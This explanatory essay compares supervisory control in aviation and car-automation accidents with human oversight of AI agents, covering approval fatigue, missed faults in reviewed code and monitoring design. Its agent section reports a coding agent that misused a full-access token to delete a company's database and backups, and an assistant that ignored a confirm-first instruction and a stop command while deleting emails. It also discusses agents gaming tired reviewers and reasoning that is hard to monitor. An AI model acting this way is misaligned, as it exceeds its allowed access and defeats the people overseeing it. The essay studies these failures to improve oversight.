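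Two other emergencies ended well, though both began with engine failures rather than automation failures. On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 flew into a flock of birds soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all thrust at about 2,800 feet. According to the NTSB's accident report, the crew landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people survived.

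The captain saw the birds a second before they struck, and within three seconds of the impact he said both engines were losing speed. He started the engine ignition and then the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. Twelve seconds after the strike he took control from the first officer, and five seconds later he called for the double engine failure checklist.

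*A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009* explains that that checklist was three pages long and was written for engine failures above 20,000 feet. It specified a speed of 300 knots for restarting the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214. Its steps included waiting 30 seconds for a restart, switching the engines off, and waiting another 30 seconds before switching them on again. The two waits would have taken more than a quarter of the time the crew had. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* records that the crew completed nine of the 15 steps in the first part and none in the other two parts.

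The first officer worked through the checklist in order, and the crew did not stop to decide which parts to leave out. Meanwhile, the captain flew, talked to the controller and looked for somewhere to land. About a minute after the strike, he declined a runway at LaGuardia and said they might end up in the river. He considered an airport in New Jersey, then rejected that too. This division of work kept the checklist from taking up the captain's attention while he chose where to land.

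The NTSB found that starting the auxiliary power unit early kept the electricity on and preserved the automatic protection against a stall. Working automation therefore still helped the crew, even though they never finished the checklist. The NTSB also concluded that they would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude, and recommended that manufacturers produce one.

Even this crew ran short of mental capacity. The captain had difficulty holding his intended speed on the final approach, which the NTSB attributed to the number of tasks he faced. The ground proximity systems also produced 15 alerts in the last minute and a half, but these did not mislead the crew, who already knew they were close to the ground and why.

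The US Airways crew had about 50 seconds less than the Air France 447 crew between the first sign of trouble and reaching the water. But they could hear what had happened, were flying in daylight and clear weather, and had a suitable frame for understanding the situation almost at once. The Air France co-pilots had to work one out at night, in cloud, from instruments that contradicted each other.

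The crew of Qantas flight 32 had plenty of time. In November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one engine of their Airbus A380 about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring and a fuel tank, and the cockpit screens filled with messages about many systems. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the captain immediately set the autopilot to hold height and heading. Because he expected the automatic thrust to slow the engines as the aircraft levelled off, and was watching for this, he noticed when it did not happen and pulled the thrust levers back himself.

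The Qantas 32 crew then circled near the airport and worked through the procedures one message at a time, which took about 50 minutes. They checked how well they could control the damaged aircraft before landing it safely. They had the time and people to follow their routines much as written. Five pilots were on the flight deck, more than usual, because the airline was carrying out a check and training exercise. The flight shows that procedures can work well when the aircraft is stable, but it is little guide to how two people would perform with a minute to act.

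### Two crashes on the road

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. It identified an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before the car reacted, to prevent needless braking. The car alerted its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 3.5 metres from her.

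The operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation can produce. The automation failed without warning for more than five seconds, and only someone already watching the road could have caught the failure in that time.

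In a March 2025 crash in China, the driver apparently responded quickly but had too little time to avoid the collision. A Xiaomi SU7 was driving at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver-assistance system on, and roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to the log Xiaomi published, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about one second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, killing three people.

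One second is fast compared with the 2.72-second average in Zhang's collection of takeover experiments. Even with no reaction time, stopping from 116 km/h takes about four seconds and 65 metres under hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, so the driver could only have slowed down further or steered away. A more attentive person might have seen the roadworks before the warning. These timings come from the manufacturer, not an independent investigation, and are given to the nearest second.

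### What recordings leave out

Investigators mostly study flights and drives that ended badly. Nobody can tell from the Uber crash alone how often operators looked away without consequence, so the operator's phone use may look more decisive in hindsight than it was. The cases of the 13 other Airbus crews, who faced the same fault and did not crash, provide a useful comparison that few accident reports include.

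Readers of the Air France timeline also know from the start that the aircraft is about to stall, whereas the co-pilots had to pick the stall warning out from other signals, some of them false. The BEA tried to allow for hindsight by asking whether another crew would have responded the same way. It judged that the surprise and the disbelief in the first stall warning were common reactions. It could not say the same of the pilot's continued pulling back on the stick, because no other crew in its comparison had done that for so long.

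Investigators have to infer what people thought from recordings of what they said and did. The BEA offers at least five possible reasons why the pilot kept the nose up. He may have been absorbed in the roll or the messages, still following an earlier plan to climb, drawn towards the clear sky above, misled by turbulence, or too overloaded to make sense of the situation. The recordings are consistent with all of these explanations, only some of which involve a shortage of attention or working memory.

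His other actions were inconsistent. He set full thrust, as the old stall training taught, but later said he had the impression of going too fast, reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. They may not have heard it, like the pilots in Dehais's experiments, or may have heard it and thought it false. A louder or more visible warning would help if they had not heard it, but not necessarily if they had thought it false.

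Investigators had an incomplete record of what the pilot saw. The aircraft recorded the airspeed shown on the left and on a standby instrument, but not the airspeed shown on the right, where he was sitting. The BEA had to reconstruct his display from other data, and for about 40 seconds it could do so only partly.

### Limited attention and poor design

Some critics object that explaining an accident by the crew's limited attention can excuse the people who built the system. Designers have long known that attention and working memory are limited. If a cockpit requires more of either than a person has, the shortage comes from the design as much as from the pilot.

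In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over flight 447, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", and that the presiding judge placed the pilots' actions within a longer chain of causes. A French pilots' union welcomed the verdict, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. In the Uber case, by contrast, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

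Airbus has blamed erratic behaviour by the crew. The 13 other flights give that argument some support, since their crews kept control of very similar aircraft. But they also weaken it, because none of those crews used the procedure that was supposed to make the fault safe. The protection had therefore already failed 13 times without causing a crash. The BEA's list of causes includes both the pilots' control inputs and the industry's failure to notice that crews were not using the procedure.

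The procedure may even have delayed a better remedy. The BEA found that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control because the procedure existed. European regulators had examined the probe icing and decided not to require airlines to replace the probes. Air France had begun replacing them voluntarily, and modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. Boeing's safety assessment had a similar weakness, because it counted a prompt response by the pilots as a safeguard without testing that response under realistic conditions.

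Designers who accept this criticism still cannot remove every demand on the crew. No display could have shown the US Airways pilots with complete certainty where to land, so somebody had to decide. But the computers on flight 447 had detected that the airspeeds disagreed and did not display this directly to the pilots. The BEA recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning for such cases. According to the NTSB, the file on that recommendation was closed in February 2019, and the response was rated "partially adequate".

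## People supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that chooses its own next step and can use tools such as a file editor or an email account. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to add a feature, and the agent will read the existing code, then write, test and correct new code. The developer's role is a form of supervisory control.

A pilot watches a continuous process and takes over while it is running, whereas an AI agent's supervisor mostly approves steps before the agent takes them or reviews the work afterwards. An aircraft keeps moving while the pilot thinks, but an agent that asks for permission waits until the supervisor answers. If the agent doesn't ask, it may finish doing damage before anyone checks its work.

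There may also be no manual mode to return to. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot can fly the aircraft, but a developer who stops a coding agent halfway has to continue from code they did not write. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, one of whom had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer had had little time to acquire the manual skill that Bainbridge worried operators would lose.

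One person may run several agents at once. In a hypothetical case, five agents each ask a question every two minutes, and a careful answer takes 30 seconds. The supervisor needs 150 seconds to answer the questions that arrive in 120 seconds, so they must either keep the agents waiting or answer less carefully. They must also recall a different goal and plan each time they switch between agents.

### A deletion in nine seconds

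On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The same command deleted the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent misused a token, a kind of password for programs, that gave it full access. Both articles rely on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane.

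To prevent the deletion, a supervisor would have had to notice that the token gave the agent far more power than its task required, that the command would delete data, that the data belonged to the live system, and that the backups would be deleted too. Those four facts could fill a person's working memory.

The supervisor would also have had very little time to react. The deletion took nine seconds, less than the ten that a Level 3 car must normally give its driver to take over. Because the agent sent only one command, pressing "stop" in the fifth second might have saved nothing. The supervisor needed to step in before the agent sent the command. The time for that could be only a moment if the agent runs without asking for approval, or as long as the supervisor likes if it stops to ask.

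Even with unlimited time, a supervisor may see nothing wrong with a single request, because steps that are each allowed can add up to something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval prompt that links a request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences.

Supervisors who notice a problem may still be unable to stop it quickly. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told an assistant called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk. She ordered it to stop by instant message, which failed, and she had to run to the computer that the agent was using (Krebs on Security, 2026). A screenshot posted by Willison (2026) shows a command labelled as deleting everything before 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue could therefore see what the agent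 was doing, but she lost time on the last step, action, because she had no working control within reach.

### Approving one step after another

Many agents ask for permission before running a command, and a long session can produce hundreds of prompts. People may start approving them without reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless.

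Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester faced only one unexpected failure, which makes the test more realistic than most. The sample was large, so the sampling error is only about two percentage points. But the testers' own files were not at risk, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by working faster. Anthropic published the figures to promote an automatic check that replaces most of these prompts, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. Even if supervisors caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers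 did, they would still approve nearly half of them.

People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. This may be because plans need changing more often. But a plan also states a goal and a method, which supervisors can compare with what they wanted more easily than they can a line of code.

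People can read an approval prompt and still miss the risk if it is badly worded. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had weaknesses that could lead to this. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Eighty reports, possibly including some of these 31, involved automatic approval.

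In the reports that showed when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it at once. By then the agent had acted, and in 40% of the cases with a known outcome, users could not recover some or all of what they had lost. People are more likely to write publicly about a wiped drive than about a minor mistake, so these figures do not describe agents' mistakes in general.

Many users eventually stop approving individual commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping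 in when something goes wrong.

The interruptions suggest that experienced users watch the agent at least some of the time, but not that they catch more errors. Someone who approves each command can refuse one without interrupting, so switching to automatic approval would probably raise the interruption rate by itself. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison is also between newer and older accounts, and people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

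### Reviewing finished work

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did much of their supervising before the agent started, by setting limits on what it could do and agreeing on a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

Afterwards, the supervisors relied on four shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. The last shortcut leaves the work unchecked where the supervisor is least able to take over. Not everyone used all four, and one developer working on a larger system said they read and approved every line.

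Twelve of the 17 people interviewed in July and August 2025 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Watching an agent has since become harder in at least one respect. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, well past Bainbridge's half-hour limit for an effective watch.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch faults in code that passes automatic checks. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a hidden fault in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

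The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more checking than the task required, but much of it could not have revealed the fault. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants checked a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence of the fault in 35, and recognised the fault in 30. In the other five of those 35, they misread the evidence.

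The largest loss therefore came at the start, when participants had to think of what might be wrong, which takes knowledge of the task. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that immediately followed a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when correct work came in between. Only six people faced the sequence with correct work in between, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks.

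Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They spent some of the extra time on the repair itself, so the gap does not show that slower review would have caught the other faults. Neither this experiment nor Anthropic's varied the amount of other work people had, so neither can show how many more errors a supervisor would miss while also answering a second agent.

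### Whether supervising wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. A supervisor has to judge the agent's work critically, stay attentive and know the task well. People who leave the work to an agent practise these things less, so they get worse at them. They also tire of approval prompts and start to approve faster. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever a tired person accepts, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim.

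Their position paper presents no new data. The evidence it cites about agents shows that developers take shortcuts and that some users find supervision tedious and hard to concentrate on. The evidence of shortcuts comes from the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi also co-wrote. The researchers interviewed each developer only once, so the study cannot show that anyone's ability declined.

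Mitchell and colleagues infer the decline from Bainbridge's argument, later research on people out of the loop, and studies of other uses of AI. In one of these studies, people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced connectivity between brain regions, but writing an essay with help is a different task from supervising an agent. The paper presents the training loop as a prediction of what might happen.

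Anthropic's testers provide more direct evidence that people get worse, but only within a session, and a break might restore their attention. Loss of skill would take much longer to appear and would not disappear overnight. The participants studied by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after seeing which of their solutions had failed, fixing 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Some may have realised that the experiment contained traps, but the result suggests that supervisors can get better when somebody tells them what they missed, though in ordinary use they may never find out.

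Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and follow over many steps. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The difference from search engines shows that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The higher interruption rate among experienced users could be an early sign of adaptation.

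The second objection is that clearer explanations and better records of what agents do will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that people need attention to use an explanation, as some of the transparency experiments also suggest, and that no display can relieve someone who has been approving prompts for hours. The explanations may also leave out what matters. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

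The third objection is that human supervision will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this reliability, and that training on people's ratings can reward fluent, agreeable answers over correct ones. This is a good reason to keep human supervision, but an automatic check could still handle routine approvals, leaving people the decisions they examine properly.

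The paper's suggested remedies include breaks, rotating staff, regular practice at doing the task without AI, and having supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's. It also suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. The paper does not test these measures. Planted errors are the most promising way to find out whether supervision works, because they measure detection directly, while supervisors' confidence and visible activity can both be misleading.

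### Rationing alerts by workload

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system for a submarine that would send supervisors fewer alerts when they are too busy to attend to them all. A sailor who operates the combat systems would also watch a network of nearly a thousand devices for attacks, helped by an AI system that flags suspicious activity and explains its reasoning. The explanations would arrive faster than anyone could read them. Many alerts would concern minor faults such as outdated printer software, and some would never clear, so the sailor might learn to ignore the display.

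The design estimates workload from data the submarine already records, so the crew do not need to wear sensors. Load would count as high if the submarine was tracking more than 15 vessels, had made three manoeuvres in the past hour, or was travelling at periscope depth. A separate estimate of exposure rises when outside communications are active, because an attack is then more likely.

For each alert, the system would weigh the risk against the sailor's estimated capacity and choose one of four actions:

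- handle the alert automatically and keep a record
- ask the sailor to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning
- ask the sailor to check all of the reasoning
- pass the alert to experts on shore, if communications allow

During a routine communications period, load is low and exposure is high, so the sailor would see more alerts. While the submarine is evading a torpedo with communications off, the system would hold back the less important ones. When load and exposure are both high, whether the system shows an alert would depend on how important it is and whether help from shore is available. Conklin and colleagues give the least detail about this case, although it is probably the most dangerous.

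Nobody has tested the design. Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that such data can predict when people will review alerts less well, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". Griffiths's air traffic experiment offers some indirect support, since participants missed more failures when they rated their workload above their own average. But those were personal ratings, whereas the submarine's data would describe the whole control room and would not show that a particular sailor had slept badly. The rules also treat a quiet watch as a time of ample capacity, which conflicts with Young and Stanton's theory.

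A wrong estimate of the sailor's workload could cause the filter to hide an important alert without the sailor knowing. The filter may also encourage the sailor to approve whatever gets through. Conklin and colleagues therefore want the system to keep every hidden alert for later inspection and to make the sailor review a sample regularly. Researchers could test the design by replaying recorded watches with planted intrusions and comparing it with a filter that ignores workload.

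### The duty in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their tendency to rely too much on the system, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse it. A coding agent on a developer's computer will usually not count as high-risk.

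Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date may have changed since then, so readers who rely on the duty may want to check the current text.

Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically meet them at each decision. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment could inspect, reject and rewrite everything the agent produced, but they left 43 of the 71 silent faults unfixed. To find out whether its overseers can do what Article 14 describes, a company would have to measure how many errors they catch.
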